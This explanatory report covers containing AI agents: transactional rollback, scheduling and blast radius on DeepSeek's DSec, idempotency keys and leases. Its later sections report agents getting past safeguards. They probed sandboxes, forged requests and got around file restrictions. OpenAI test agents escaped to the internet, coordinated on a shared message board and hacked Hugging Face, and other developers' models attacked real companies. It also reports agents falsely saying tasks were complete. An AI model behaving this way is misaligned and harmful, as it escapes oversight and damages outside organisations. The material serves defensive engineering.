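An agent can't undo a sent email, because a correction doesn't make people forget what they read. The runtime can only delay such an action until everything else has succeeded.

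*Atomix* (Mohammadi, Potamitis and colleagues, 2026) combines these methods. For each tool, a developer writes a small *adapter* that declares what the tool reads or changes and whether its effects are reversible. In the paper's example, an agent books a flight, a hotel and a car, and then emails a confirmation. Atomix makes the reservations immediately and holds the email. If the flight booking fails, Atomix cancels the reservations it has made, in reverse order, and deletes the email. If everything succeeds, it sends the email and treats the reservations as final.

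Several agents may work on the same order or file, so Atomix also controls when each transaction may commit. Every transaction *T* has a number *e(T)* for its place in the sequence. For each resource *r*, such as an order, the system keeps a number *frontier(r)*, which reaches a given value only when all transactions on *r* with lower numbers have finished. *T* can commit only if *frontier(r)* ≥ *e(T)* for every resource that it has read or may change. If something that *T* read has changed since, Atomix cancels *T* and retries it with the new data. Without these checks, one agent could change the delivery address on an order that another has just cancelled.

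In a test with four agents working on the same order, transactions prevented all conflicting changes in 100 runs. Without transactions, there were about five per run. Locking the order for each agent's entire job also prevented conflicts, but made agents wait 112 milliseconds on average.

Mohammadi and colleagues then tested 500 jobs that should have ended without sending an email, for example because a tool failed or data had changed. The table shows how many sent it anyway. Every method delivered all 500 emails in a matching set of valid jobs.

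| Method | Emails sent by mistake, out of 500 |
|---|---|
| No transactions | 500 |
| Compensating actions only | 400 |
| Return to a checkpoint and repeat | 200 |
| Atomix | 0 |
| Atomix, with email wrongly declared reversible | 300 |

Two older transaction methods also sent none, but they needed 30 and 50 lines of code for the email tool, compared with 17 for an Atomix adapter. Atomix's protection depends heavily on the adapter, as the last row shows. If a developer declares an effect wrongly, Atomix lets it through, and if a tool has no adapter, Atomix doesn't control it.

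Atomix's main advantage is that it holds back irreversible effects. With GPT-4.1, an older OpenAI model, and a 30 percent chance of a fault in each tool call, agents finished 57 percent of customer-service tasks cleanly with Atomix and 53 percent with checkpoints and repetition, a difference that could easily be due to chance. If a job has two irreversible effects and one fails after Atomix has released the other, Atomix can only report that the job is half done. Preventing this would require both outside services to support a shared commit, which ordinary email servers don't.

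### Checking the whole job before the commit

Atomix controls when effects become final but doesn't check whether they are right. Developers can add their own check before the commit. *Cordon* (Chen, Dong and colleagues, 2026) is designed around such a check.

Suppose an agent investigating a service failure reads a log that contains a secret key, summarizes the log, and posts the summary to the team's chat. A policy gate that examines one call at a time may allow all three steps. Cordon keeps file changes in a *shadow* copy and outside actions in an *outbox*, and records which earlier results each came from. Before the commit, it checks the whole record against its rules, finds a path from the secret to the chat message, and blocks the message. Unlike CaMeL's planner, an agent under Cordon can decide each step as it goes.

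The shadow copy also shows effects that aren't obvious from a command's text. In one test, a cleanup command stayed inside the permitted folder but deleted far more files than the rules allowed. Cordon found the deletions in the shadow copy and discarded them. A person who approves a job at this point can see what the commands did instead of having to predict it from their text.

Chen and colleagues tested 45 jobs in which a series of steps leads to a harmful result. Without protection, the agent caused the harm in all 45. Simplified versions of existing defenses stopped 14, and Cordon stopped all 45. The researchers built these jobs around five kinds of risk that their rules cover, so the result doesn't show how Cordon would handle an unexpected kind.

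Agents completed about as many ordinary tasks with Cordon as without it on parts of two benchmarks. The effect on speed is harder to judge, because the researchers measured it on the 45 risky jobs. When a person approved the risky actions, the average job took 31.35 seconds, 22.7 percent longer than without Cordon. Excluding the wait for approval, jobs took about a quarter less time than without Cordon, partly because Cordon cut some of them short. Harmless jobs would not save time this way.

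Cordon's rollback took a median of 4.17 milliseconds, and the agent could continue correctly in all 15 trials. Restoring the project with Git's basic command left a median of 73 differences in the files, and the agent could not continue in any trial. Git's command restores only files that Git tracks, and the failed steps had created untracked ones. But Cordon's snapshots skip certain folders to save time, including the one where JavaScript projects keep their packages, so an operator should check that a rollback covers a library upgrade.

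### The library upgrade with a commit at the end

For the example job, an operator could combine these methods as follows:

| Step | Before the commit | If the job fails |
|---|---|---|
| Upgrade the library | Install it in a new layer of the project's files | Discard the layer and restore running processes |
| Run the tests | Save a checkpoint, run them, record the result, roll back | Nothing more to do |
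| Add the new column | Carry it out immediately | Compensate: remove the column while it is empty |
| Drop "old_status" | Hold | Delete the request |
| Email the team | Hold, and send last | Delete the request |

The runtime sends the email last because the email reports on the other steps. If the runtime sent it first and the database then failed to drop the column, the team would receive a false report. If the other steps succeed and only the email fails, the runtime can usually try again.

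This plan would still break the monthly report. The tests don't cover it, so the job would pass its check and the runtime would drop the column. A better plan is to replace the irreversible action with a reversible one. The agent could rename the column to "old_status_unused" and leave the deletion until after the next monthly report. Programs that need the column would then fail visibly, and anyone with access could restore the old name in seconds. The unused column would take up some storage, and somebody would have to remember to delete it.

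Many irreversible actions can have a similar waiting period. A runtime can move files to a trash folder, save emails as drafts, or disable an account before deleting it. Adding these delays is probably the most useful habit an operator can adopt from this approach, since they give people time to notice a mistake that no automatic check would find.

### Approvals and permissions that no longer hold

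Even when rollback restores every file and process correctly, the restored state describes the world as it was at the checkpoint, and the world outside the sandbox has changed since then. Wu and colleagues argue that a correct rollback can therefore still be unsafe.

Suppose that at 10:00 the user approves dropping the column "old_status", and the runtime saves a checkpoint that includes the approval. At 10:30, a colleague starts using the column in a new report. At 11:00, the job fails and the runtime rolls back to the checkpoint. The agent again has a genuine approval to drop the column, but the user gave it before the report used that column. A rollback can also restore a list of recipients that includes someone who has since left the company, or a permission that an administrator has since withdrawn.

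A rollback can also erase the agent's record of what it has done. If the agent emails the team and then returns to a checkpoint from before the email, it may send the email again. Repeating a payment could charge the customer twice. A further difficulty with agents is that the model may choose different steps after a rollback, so an approval or test result from the first attempt may not apply to the second.

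Wu and colleagues looked for these problems in 1,735 runs with five agent systems, returning each run to a randomly chosen checkpoint. The restored state conflicted with the outside world in 11 percent of runs. In 2 percent, the agent lost the record of an outside effect, though few of the tasks had lasting outside effects. In 68 percent, the agent got a different result after the rollback, and the difference could affect the task. The researchers counted anything that could change a task's outcome as relevant to security, so these figures measure how often the conditions for harm arise rather than how often harm occurs.

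If a job fails between taking an outside action and saving the checkpoint that records it, the agent can repeat or skip the action, depending on which step came first. The researchers made 96 jobs involving payments, messages and similar actions fail at this point. When the action came first, 90 jobs went wrong, typically because the agent repeated it. When the checkpoint came first, 93 went wrong, typically because the agent skipped an action it had never carried out. A scheduler that restarts a job after a machine fails can cause the same kind of error.

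Several remedies exist for particular cases:

- **Give each outside action a unique number.** A service that receives the same number twice can ignore the repeat. Cordon also refuses to resend an action unless it has evidence that the earlier attempt did not go through.
- **Limit each approval.** Cordon ties an approval to one action, one destination and a period of time. The record that someone has used an approval should stay outside the checkpoint, since a rollback would otherwise make the approval valid again.
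- **Save exact values.** Wu and colleagues found 1,357 references in agents' saved states whose meaning depends on outside circumstances, such as "now" and "current state". A date or version number keeps its meaning after a rollback.
- **Check the outside world again.** Atomix cancels a transaction if data it read has changed. However, it only counts changes made through Atomix, so it would miss a colleague who edits the database directly.
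- **Keep credentials outside the sandbox.** With a credential broker, the checkpoint contains only a placeholder. The broker uses the current secret and can refuse a request if the operator has withdrawn the permission.

None of these covers everything that a restored state may depend on, and Wu and colleagues found no general mechanism for this in the systems they reviewed. In *Always-On Agents*, Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues (2026) surveyed 435 works on agents that keep information between tasks, and found much more research on storing and retrieving that information than on controlling or recovering it. They warn that a saved credential can grant access long after the user meant it to expire. Until a runtime can check these dependencies itself, it is safer to ask again for approval of any irreversible action that follows a rollback, although this brings back some of the prompts that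 working on a copy was meant to avoid.

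## Placing agents on many machines so that failures stay local

Rollback can repair an agent's sandbox after a mistake, but it does little for other agents that the mistake has already stopped. If one agent crashes the kernel of a machine that runs a thousand containers, all thousand stop. The cluster's scheduler had already determined the size of that loss when it chose what else to run on the machine.

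Some engineers treat the scheduler as a safety component. It decides which agents share a machine, how much memory and processor time each may use, where the agent loop runs, and when a sandbox stops. A strong boundary makes an escape or a crash less likely, while *placement*, the choice of which machine runs a sandbox, limits how many other sandboxes are affected if one happens. The scheduler can also limit harm that checks on single actions would miss, such as ten thousand agents bringing down a server by downloading the same package in the same minute.

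DeepSeek, a Chinese AI developer, trains and tests its agents on a platform called DSec, one of the largest systems of this kind that anyone has described in detail. In *reinforcement learning*, the training method DeepSeek uses, a model attempts many tasks, a program scores the attempts, and training makes successful behavior more likely. Each attempt needs its own environment, and one job may request up to 32,000 sandboxes. According to *DeepSeek Elastic Compute (DSec)*, a *scale unit* of about 160 machines, or *nodes*, serves about 3 million sandboxes a day, holds up to 380,000 at once, and can create more than 5,000 per second.

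### A request's path through DSec

Suppose a training program requests a container with 4 processor cores and 4 gigabytes of memory. The container may contact Python's package index but not JavaScript's, and it should stop after 300 seconds without activity.

An access-management service first checks the user's identity and permissions. The *placement engine* then discards nodes that are unhealthy or lack something the request needs, such as a graphics processor (GPU). It samples a few of the remaining nodes at random and picks the least loaded. A gateway, the API server, forwards the request to that node, where a program called the *edge* checks whether the container fits in the node's current free capacity. If it does, the edge prepares the container's storage and network rules and starts it. If not, the edge rejects the request, and the placement engine has to find another node.

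Sending each request to the least loaded of all 160 nodes would fail in a burst, because a monitoring service collects each node's load only from time to time. Until the next update, thousands of sandboxes would go to the same node. If the engine instead samples three nodes for each request and chooses the least loaded of them, any particular node appears in about 1.9 percent of the samples (3/160). If 5,000 requests arrive within a second, the node with the lowest reported load receives about 94 of them. Each copy of the placement engine also adds its own recent placements to the last reported loads, but not those made by the other copies.

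The engine's information about the cluster is therefore always slightly wrong. *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (2026), the company's report on a model trained with DSec, explains that agent sandboxes don't need a scheduler with a perfectly current view as long as each node enforces its own safety limits. A node takes on more work only by accepting sandboxes, and it can measure its own load without contacting any other machine. If the engine estimates that a node is 60 percent full when it is actually 95 percent full, the node refuses the container. The container then needs a second placement attempt, but the machine isn't overloaded. This refusal is a form of *admission control*, which means rejecting or delaying work when a machine lacks the resources for it.

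A scheduler with an exact view of the cluster would have to coordinate every placement, and a fault in it could stop all new work. DSec's placement engines and monitoring service keep no permanent records. If one fails, an operator can start a replacement, which rebuilds its view by querying the nodes.

The node's veto applies only to new sandboxes, however, so sandboxes the node has already accepted can still exhaust its memory if many grow together. This is possible because DSec allocates sandboxes more resources in total than a machine has, since few use their full share at once. A node also can't enforce a rule that spans machines, such as allowing only one agent at a time to change a certain database. Such rules need the leases described below.

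### Who shares a machine, and what each agent may use

DSec offers four kinds of sandbox: short function calls in existing containers, ordinary containers, Firecracker microVMs, and full virtual machines. The user chooses the kind, so a careless choice can put risky work behind a weak boundary. DSec reduces this risk by running function calls and containers inside virtual machines, which add a second boundary. Successive function calls reuse the same container, and DSec tries to remove what each task leaves behind but does not guarantee it. One task might therefore affect the next, so function calls are unsuitable for work that involves secrets.

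The GPU servers, which run the models and the training software, are on a separate network from the sandboxes. The API server is the only permitted path between the two. An agent that breaks out of its sandbox therefore can't contact a GPU server directly. However, every command and result passes through the API server, so a flaw in it could expose the GPU servers, which DeepSeek most wants to protect. GitLab's advice to treat such services as if they faced the internet applies here too.

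Quotas limit how much a project can consume, but they don't ensure that an agent uses its share sensibly. A project can contain subprojects, and DSec lets agents create them through the same interface that people use. An agent with a quota of 100 sandboxes could divide them among five helper agents. It can't give a helper a permission that it lacks itself. A subproject's limits also can't exceed those of its parent, so an agent can't escape its quota by creating a subproject with a larger one.

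DSec can also change a task's network rules while the task runs, so an operator could block package downloads partway through the library upgrade.

An idle timeout shuts down sandboxes that nobody is using. An abandoned sandbox wastes memory and may contain a leftover process or a password that is still valid. But an idle timeout doesn't stop a runaway agent that keeps issuing commands, so the operator also needs a limit on total running time or spending.

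DSec also runs different users' sandboxes on different machines, so a memory shortage or kernel crash affects only one user's work. This lowers density, because spare capacity on one user's machines can't be used for another user's sandboxes. On a larger scale, DeepSeek divides its machines into several scale units and keeps different experiments apart.

The units are not fully separate because they load the software for each sandbox from a shared file system, and a failure there could affect every unit. DSec also builds sandboxes from shared layers, including toolkits that many tasks use. Whatever the scheduler does, a faulty new version of a toolkit would reach sandboxes on every machine that loads it. An operator can limit this by releasing the new version to a few nodes first.

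### How many sandboxes one kernel fault stops

At its peak, a scale unit runs 380,000 sandboxes on 160 nodes, an average of 2,375 per node. A kernel crash stops every sandbox that shares that kernel. *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* describes dividing each physical machine into several virtual machines, each tied to one part of the processor and the memory nearest to it, and running containers inside them. DeepSeek reports that a machine could then run more than 2,500 containers without noticeable slowdown, up from about 1,000.

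If *D* sandboxes share a kernel, a fault in that kernel stops all *D* of them. Suppose one sandbox in a million crashes its kernel. With 3 million sandboxes a day, this happens three times a day and stops about 3*D* sandboxes. The table assumes full machines.

| Arrangement | Sandboxes per machine | Sandboxes per kernel (*D*) | Stopped per day by three crashes | Machines needed for 380,000 sandboxes |
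|---|---|---|---|---|
| Containers on one kernel | 1,000 | 1,000 | 3,000 | 380 |
| Containers on one kernel, packed more densely | 2,500 | 2,500 | 7,500 | 152 |
| Containers in eight virtual machines | 2,500 | About 313 | About 940 | 152 |
| MicroVMs | 800 | 1 | 3 | 475 |

The densities come from DeepSeek's two reports, but the second row is hypothetical because DeepSeek reached 2,500 only by dividing the machine. The crash rate and the number of virtual machines are illustrative.

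Dividing the machine into eight virtual machines reduces the loss from a kernel fault by seven eighths without requiring more machines. MicroVMs nearly eliminate the loss but require three times as many machines. These figures cover only faults in the kernel that the sandbox uses directly. A fault in the host's kernel, beneath the virtual machines, would stop all 2,500 containers or all 800 microVMs.

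Density matters so much here because agents cause the crashes. The number of crashes depends on the number of agents, and the loss from each crash is proportional to *D*, so the average total loss also grows in proportion to *D*. If failing hardware caused the crashes, at a fixed rate per machine, density would not affect the average loss, because halving it would halve the loss from each failure but double the number of machines that can fail.

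A scheduler must also decide whether to spread one user's sandboxes over many machines. If a job of 32,000 sandboxes is spread evenly over 160 machines, each holds 200, and the job loses 0.6 percent of its work when one fails. But a crash on any of the 160 can affect the job, including crashes that other users' agents cause. If the job has 13 machines to itself, other users' agents can't crash them, but the job loses up to 8 percent of its work when one fails. Spreading is probably better for a training run that can discard a few attempts. Giving each job its own machines is better when the operator worries that an escaped agent could read other customers' data, because then the number of customers on a machine matters more than the number of sandboxes.

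### What agents did to the platform

Some of DeepSeek's agents on DSec looked for the answers to their tasks in places the task designers had not intended. They searched the platform's own files and logs, scanned the network for servers that might hold a finished solution, tried to forge requests to the service that runs commands in the sandbox, and tried to replace the program that the service uses as its shell. After DeepSeek restricted access to files and internal connections, one agent tried to get around the restriction with a low-level disk operation, which damaged the file system and forced it to shut down. The agent was presumably only looking for an answer, but the attempt could have disrupted any other work that used the disk.

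Other agents did damage through ordinary mistakes. One searched every file on the system for a string, including special files that report the kernel's state, and triggered a kernel bug that crashed the machine. Another was supposed to attack a separate target computer but ran the attack commands in its own container and crashed the kernel there. A third ran a command that prints text endlessly, and the platform saved tens of gigabytes of the output.

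To catch both the forged requests and the text search, a scheduler would have had to be designed for hostile agents as well as honest but clumsy ones. Searching text is normal for a programmer, so checks for hostile behavior alone would have missed it.

DeepSeek responded mainly with access controls. Besides the network rules for each task, it uses AppArmor, a Linux feature that limits which files and connections a program can use. These limits apply even to an agent running as root, the administrator account, in its sandbox. DeepSeek also counts an attempt as a failure if the agent crashes its environment, and reports this to the training software. The penalty may make crashes rarer, but it doesn't prevent them.

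According to *DeepSeek Elastic Compute (DSec)*, these controls address only part of the problem and offer no general defense against destructive acts such as triggering kernel bugs. Its experiments measure speed and memory use but do not test the access controls. AppArmor itself may be a weak point, because agents exploited a recently disclosed memory flaw in it, according to *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash*. This is a good reason to keep running the container inside a virtual machine.

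Agents on different machines can still work together if they can all write to the same service, as agents at OpenAI did in 2026.

### Where the agent loop runs

The scheduler places the agent loop as well as the tools, and the loop's location affects what an attacker can reach and what a crash destroys.

| Location of the loop | What hostile code in the sandbox can reach | What happens in a crash |
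|---|---|---|
| Inside the sandbox, with the tools | The loop, its history and any credentials it holds | Loop and tools stop together |
| Beside the sandbox, in a separate process or container | Whatever the loop accepts as tool results | The loop can survive a crash of the sandbox and report it |
| In a central service for many sandboxes | Whatever the service accepts as tool results | A sandbox crash stops one agent's tools; a crash of the service stops every agent |

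DeepSeek first ran the loop on the GPU servers, next to the model and the training software, which kept it away from the code that agents wrote. However, DeepSeek's cluster routinely interrupts training jobs to give the GPUs to more urgent work. Each interruption destroyed the loop but left the sandbox with the agent's half-finished files. To continue, the training software had to reconcile the restored conversation with the sandbox.

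In version 4.1 of its model, DeepSeek moved the loop to DSec. The loop and its tools now run together in an *agent sandbox*. A separate *worker container* manages that sandbox, records the attempt in a standard form, and communicates with the training software. Neither runs on the GPU servers, so a training job can stop and later reconnect to an agent whose state is intact. In the meantime, DSec frees memory by freezing a container or saving a microVM to disk, and it resumes the sandbox when the next request arrives.

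DeepSeek made the change to simplify recovery, and its effect on security is mixed. Software that reads untrusted tool results no longer runs on the GPU servers, so a flaw in it exposes less. But the loop now shares a sandbox with code the agent writes, which could interfere with the loop. The worker container and the agent sandbox together hold the only complete record of the attempt, so hostile code could presumably falsify the sandbox's part. An operator who relies on such records to detect misbehavior should keep a copy where the agent's code can't write.

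*Linglong Agent Service* (Zhang and Jiang, 2026) describes a central *parent* service that keeps the conversation history, the tool descriptions and the connection to the model. Each request to the parent selects one *child*, another computer that runs the file and shell commands. For example, a developer could direct an agent to a laboratory machine without storing a model key or old conversations there. If hostile code takes over the child, it finds little about the agent's other work. The parent also records which machine carried out each turn, so an operator can later trace a change to the machine that made it.

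The central service also creates new ways to fail. The parent can operate every connected child, so whoever takes over the parent gains access to all of them. A request that doesn't name a child runs on the parent itself, even if the same session used a child a moment earlier. Linglong's browser interface always supplies the name, but another program might omit it. A cleanup command meant for a disposable test machine would then run on the computer that holds all the histories. If the requested folder doesn't exist on the child, Linglong uses the child's default folder and records a warning. Refusing to run commands that change files would be safer in both cases.

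Stopping work is also difficult. When the parent times out waiting for a child's reply, the child may keep running the command. The model then receives an error and may start the command again before the first run has ended. To stop an agent, a scheduler must therefore stop its processes on the machine where they run and confirm that they have ended.

Zhang and Jiang state that Linglong has no sandbox, no permissions for individual tools, and no isolation between customers. All 1,969 of its automated Python tests passed, but these check that the program behaves as its developers intended, not its speed, its reliability with many machines, or its resistance to attack. Linglong shows that an operator can separate reasoning from execution, but every child would need one of the boundaries described earlier before Linglong could contain an agent.

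### Agents that exhaust a shared service

Agents on separate machines can still harm one another through a shared service. *HIVEMIND* (Agyemang, Kponyo and colleagues, 2026) describes a case in which 11 coding agents shared one account with a model provider. Three of them stopped when their connections failed. Each had used about 45,000 *tokens*, the small pieces of text by which providers measure and bill usage, and its unfinished work was lost. The connections failed because the agents sent too many requests at the same time, although none of them had malfunctioned.

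HiveMind is a proxy between the agents and the provider. It caps how many requests are in progress at once and tracks the provider's limits. It halves that cap when a request fails or replies become slow, and raises it gradually when replies are fast again. If at least half of the last 20 requests failed, it sends nothing for ten seconds and then tries a single request. Each agent also has a token budget. The proxy warns the agent at 85 percent of the budget, and at 100 percent it saves the agent's state and stops it, so one agent caught in a loop can't use up everyone's allowance. The proxy also retries failed requests after a delay, so the agent sees only a slower reply.

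The researchers tested HiveMind with simulated agents and a simulated provider. With five agents, nothing failed either way. With 10 to 50 agents, 72 to 100 percent failed without the proxy and 0 to 18 percent with it. They then switched off parts of the proxy in a scenario with 11 agents:

| Configuration | Agents that failed, out of 11 |
|---|---|
| All parts | 0 |
| Without the limit on simultaneous requests | 0 |
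| Without slowing down after errors and slow replies | 1 |
| Without retries | 7 |
| Only the limit on simultaneous requests | 9 |

Retrying from one central place mattered most. Agyemang and colleagues argue, plausibly but without testing it, that agents which retry independently tend to do so at the same moment and overload the service again. Their simulated agents gave up at the first error they couldn't recover from, which makes the results without the proxy look worse than they would for agents with their own retries. The complete system lost 18 percent of the agents in one run of this scenario and none in another, so a difference of one or two agents means little. In tests with real models on local servers, no agent failed with or without HiveMind, so those tests show only that the proxy adds less than 3 milliseconds per request.

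A scheduler can reduce the same problem earlier by starting agents a few seconds apart. DeepSeek also runs several copies of shared services such as package mirrors, and its network redirects traffic within seconds if one copy fails.

Automatic retries are fairly safe for requests to a model, because a second reply costs money but usually changes nothing else. They are much riskier for requests that change something. *Where Does Exactly-Once Live?* (Li, 2026) tested agents on simulated services for payments, email and similar work. When automatic retries were added beneath the agent, the share of jobs in which every action happened exactly once fell from 72 to 50 percent.

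### Restarted agents and repeated actions

Suppose a user asks an agent to send 500 dollars to Bob. The bank makes the transfer, and then the agent's machine fails. The scheduler detects the failure and restarts the agent on another machine from its last checkpoint, which was saved before the transfer. The agent finds no record of a payment and pays Bob again. This duplicate payment happens even though the scheduler worked correctly.

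Ordinary payment software prevents this with the unique request numbers described earlier, called *idempotency keys*. They work only if the program reuses the number when it repeats a request, but an agent may generate a new one. Zheng, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *ACRFence*, gave an agent a simulated bank that detected repeated reference numbers. They let the agent make a transfer and then restored it to an earlier checkpoint. In all 10 trials, the model produced a new reference number and the bank paid twice. The bank never paid twice in 10 trials without a restore.

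Turning off the model's randomness doesn't reliably solve this, because small rounding differences in the hardware can still change its text. An attacker can also exploit this weakness. If Bob runs a service that the agent contacts after the payment, such as one that confirms receipts, he can send a reply that crashes the agent and collect another payment after every restart. Zheng and colleagues surveyed 12 agent frameworks, which are libraries for building agents, and found that none guarantees a tool call takes effect only once.

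One way to recover from an interruption is to save the result of every command and return the saved result if the agent repeats the command. DSec originally worked this way. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) describes how DSec logged each sandbox's commands and results and, after an interruption, replayed the saved results up to the point where the agent had stopped. This saved time and avoided repeating commands that would do harm if run twice. DeepSeek also saved the model's text as the model produced it, so a resumed agent could continue from the same text.

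Replay is harder if the model generates its request again, because the new request may not match the log. Zheng and colleagues propose a design called ACRFence, which uses a second model to compare the new request with the logged one. If they differ only in details such as the reference number, the agent receives the old result. If the recipient has changed, ACRFence blocks the request until someone explicitly starts a new line of work. The researchers have not yet built or tested the design, and note that the second model could misclassify a request or be manipulated by an attacker's text.

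A log also can't contain a result that never arrived, so it doesn't help in the gap between an outside action and the record of it, which Wu and colleagues tested.

**Idempotency keys from the runtime.** Li proves that checking the bank's records before paying again is not enough to rule out a double payment. The check works if the first payment has already appeared in the records, but the request may still be on its way. Suppose a request receives no reply. In one case, the request is lost. In the other, the bank will carry it out after a delay *δ*. Let *λ* be the time before a completed payment appears in the records. Until *δ* + *λ* has passed, every check returns the same result in both cases. An agent that always finishes the job within some time *T* after a lost request must send it again within *T*. If *δ* is greater than *T* + *λ*, the agent will also resend the delayed request and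 pay twice. Waiting longer helps only if the agent knows the longest possible delay, which few services publish.

Li's experiments, 25,930 runs with nine recent models, fit this analysis. The table shows how often the strongest models repeated an action after a deliberate fault, despite instructions to do everything exactly once.

| Fault | Runs with a repeated action |
|---|---|
| The action succeeded, but the reply was lost | 0.5% |
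| The request was still on its way | 56% |
| The network delivered the request twice | 74% |

When every service accepted idempotency keys, agents used them in 98 percent of runs, and the overall share of runs with a repeated action fell from 28 to 4 percent. In those 4 percent, the agent had left the key out of its first attempt or changed it for the second. These rates cover only runs with a fault, so they don't show how often faults occur in practice. An operator can't rely on the agent to report a repeated action, because in 90 percent of the runs with one, the agent said it had completed the task.

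The runtime, rather than the model, should therefore create the key. Before sending a payment request, the runtime saves the exact request and a new key outside the sandbox, where a rollback can't erase them. It then sends the request and saves the result. After a restart, it resends any request without a saved result, unchanged and with the same key, before the model continues. The bank returns the old result if it has already paid, or pays now if the first request never arrived.

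Some designs instead calculate the key from the request. *Verified Tool Calls Improve LLM Agent Reliability Under Non-Atomic Failures* (2026) combines the agent's identity, the type of action, the content and the approximate time. A repeat with the same content gets the same key only if it falls within the same time period, and a reworded message gets a new key. *Agent-First Tool API* (2026) uses only selected fields, such as the ones that define a support ticket, and returns the earlier result if a key repeats within 24 hours. This tolerates some rewording, but it can also block a second action that the user wants, such as another payment of the same amount to the same person. A saved key from the runtime avoids both errors after a crash, because it identifies one particular request regardless of its content.

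**Leases and fencing tokens.** Keys don't prevent two copies of an agent from running at once. A scheduler often can't tell a dead machine from one that has lost its network connection. If it starts a replacement agent while the original is still running, both copies may edit the same database and undo each other's work.

A *lease* is permission to act for a limited time. The scheduler might let an agent change the staging database for 60 seconds, and the agent must renew the lease to continue. If the scheduler loses contact with the agent, it waits for the lease to expire before starting a replacement. The original agent should stop by itself when it can't renew.

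But a copy can't check its lease while it is frozen. Suppose the original checks its lease with one second left, and then its machine freezes for two minutes. When the machine resumes, the original carries out the change it was about to make, even though the replacement has been running for some time. The network can also delay a request from the original until after the replacement has started.

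A *fencing token* stops the late change at the database. The scheduler numbers the leases in increasing order, and the agent includes its lease number in every request. The database, or a tool in front of it, records the highest number it has received and rejects any request with a lower one. If the original has lease 7 and the replacement has lease 8, the database rejects the original's requests once it has received one from the replacement. Here again, the last component to handle a request can correct for another component's outdated information, as a DSec node does when it rejects a sandbox that doesn't fit.

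An operator needs both fencing tokens and idempotency keys. If the original agent pays Bob under lease 7 and then dies, its replacement's payment carries the valid number 8, so the payment service can recognize the duplicate only if both payments use the same idempotency key. Fencing tokens are still needed because an idempotency key doesn't stop an old copy of the agent from making a different change that is no longer wanted.

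In the library upgrade, most steps need little of this protection. Installing the same version of a package twice does no harm, and an attempt to add a column that already exists simply fails. The email is harder because a typical mail server checks neither keys nor lease numbers. The operator can add both checks to the email tool that runs outside the sandbox, but the tool can still fail after it hands the message to the mail server and before it records this. Its records then won't show whether the team received the email. The tool should probably send the message again, because a second copy is only a small nuisance. After a similar failure, a payment tool whose bank accepts no keys should stop and ask a person.

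## Whether the boundaries hold: what the failures of 2026 show

The email tool's checks, like most of the other protections, work only if agents can't get around the boundaries. In 2026, several AI developers disclosed that their agents had entered other organizations' systems after getting past a boundary or finding none in place.

Most of these cases come from tests of hacking ability, for which the developers had switched off their products' usual safeguards. The cases are therefore better evidence about whether sandboxes can contain agents than about how often a customer's agent would try to leave one.

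### An approved service with flaws

OpenAI tested its models' hacking skills in containers with no direct internet connection, which got software from an internal package service. In July 2026, agents exploited previously unknown flaws in this service and reached the internet through it. They were looking for the answers to their test tasks and inferred that Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, might have them. According to OpenAI's technical report, the agents ran code on 41 of Hugging Face's production workers, gained administrator-level control of one cluster, and downloaded four private code repositories.

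The agents reached the internet on July 8 and broke into Hugging Face between July 11 and 13. OpenAI's monitoring raised the decisive alert on July 19, which was 11 days after the agents got out. The next day, OpenAI linked the activity to Hugging Face, which had announced the break-in four days earlier.

OpenAI had missed earlier chances to stop this. In late May, one of its teams noticed agents using internet access they shouldn't have had. On June 27, responders traced suspicious network activity to the hacking test, but the on-call staff advised that the test could continue. On July 5, after agents overloaded the package service, responders discovered that agents had administrator control of it. OpenAI rebuilt the service, blocked the flaws it knew about and resumed testing on July 7. Within a day, agents used a different flaw to reach the internet again.

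Agents also got past the boundaries around their code. On July 9, two of them gained full control of the virtual machine that enclosed their sandbox. One then tried to contact the internet, and a network control blocked it until it found a way around through the package service. On July 19, agents escaped from a container through a publicly known kernel flaw that was still present on the host. The same day, agents read 956 stored secrets, including credentials for OpenAI's security monitoring.

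OpenAI ran these tests without the classifiers that block hacking in its products or the instructions and automatic reviewer that Codex uses. In later preliminary experiments, Codex's usual runtime and instructions reduced the rate of attacks on infrastructure outside the agents' task by more than 99 percent. A customer's agent is therefore probably much less likely to attempt such an attack, though the boundary is no stronger.

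In its first repairs, OpenAI blocked all outgoing traffic, moved every research workload into a microVM, and removed the package service from the research sandboxes.

### Separate agents with a shared place to write

The package service also failed to keep agents apart. Each run had its own container, and OpenAI did not intend agents on different tasks to communicate. But they all shared a credential that let them write to the service as well as read from it. On May 12, an agent left a note there asking for a missing file. Others found it and replied, and the service became a message board. METR, an organization that evaluates AI models, counted about 1,200 agents on the board in July, of which about 700 joined the attack on Hugging Face.

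The board greatly increased the blast radius, because every agent could use what one had found. On July 10, for example, an agent posted 14 working Hugging Face credentials for the others. If each of 1,200 agents working separately has one chance in a thousand of finding a way out, about one gets out on average. The chance that at least one finds a way out is about 70 percent (1 − 0.999¹²⁰⁰), and if the agents share what they learn, all 1,200 can then use it.

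OpenAI noticed the board fairly quickly, about two weeks after the first note. In early July, however, the leaders responsible for incidents still did not understand its significance. The rebuild on July 6 removed the shared credential from new workloads, but agents had a new board two days later. On July 20, OpenAI disabled 311 message repositories.

The tests encouraged this behavior. The 898 tasks include 198 that no model has solved, some of which may be impossible. These 198 make up 22 percent of all tasks but 93 percent of the tasks agents discussed on the board.

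### Test environments left open by mistake

In Anthropic's cases, the agents had no network boundary to break. A partner had built hacking tests for the company. Each prompt stated that the model had no internet access, but a configuration mistake had left the connection open. Anthropic's September 2026 assessment describes four incidents across seven runs and four models. Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious software package that 15 outside systems installed and then entered a security company's database. Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company that shared a name with the fictional target and deleted some of its records. Here too, the models ran without their usual cyber safeguards.

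Nobody noticed the four incidents when they happened. Anthropic found three of them in July, when OpenAI's disclosure prompted it to search its records. It missed the fourth, which dated from January and came to light in August.

Meta disclosed that one of its models hacked another company after a misconfigured test gave it internet access, and Google confirmed that Gemini hacked three companies during tests in May. According to Associated Press' *A Timeline of Developments in AI Safety* (2026), the security firm Irregular ran both companies' tests and attributed Meta's incident to an issue that Anthropic had already disclosed. One contractor's mistake may therefore explain incidents at more than one developer, so these incidents shouldn't count as independent evidence that such mistakes are common.

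### Internet access granted on purpose

The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, deliberately gave agents internet access in some of its hacking tests. The agents were supposed to stay within the scope of the task, but no sandbox enforced that limit. The institute counted 19 unsanctioned actions, which occurred in 10 of 122 runs, according to *AI Agents Security Breach Hit 10 Orgs in 2026* (Cross, 2026).

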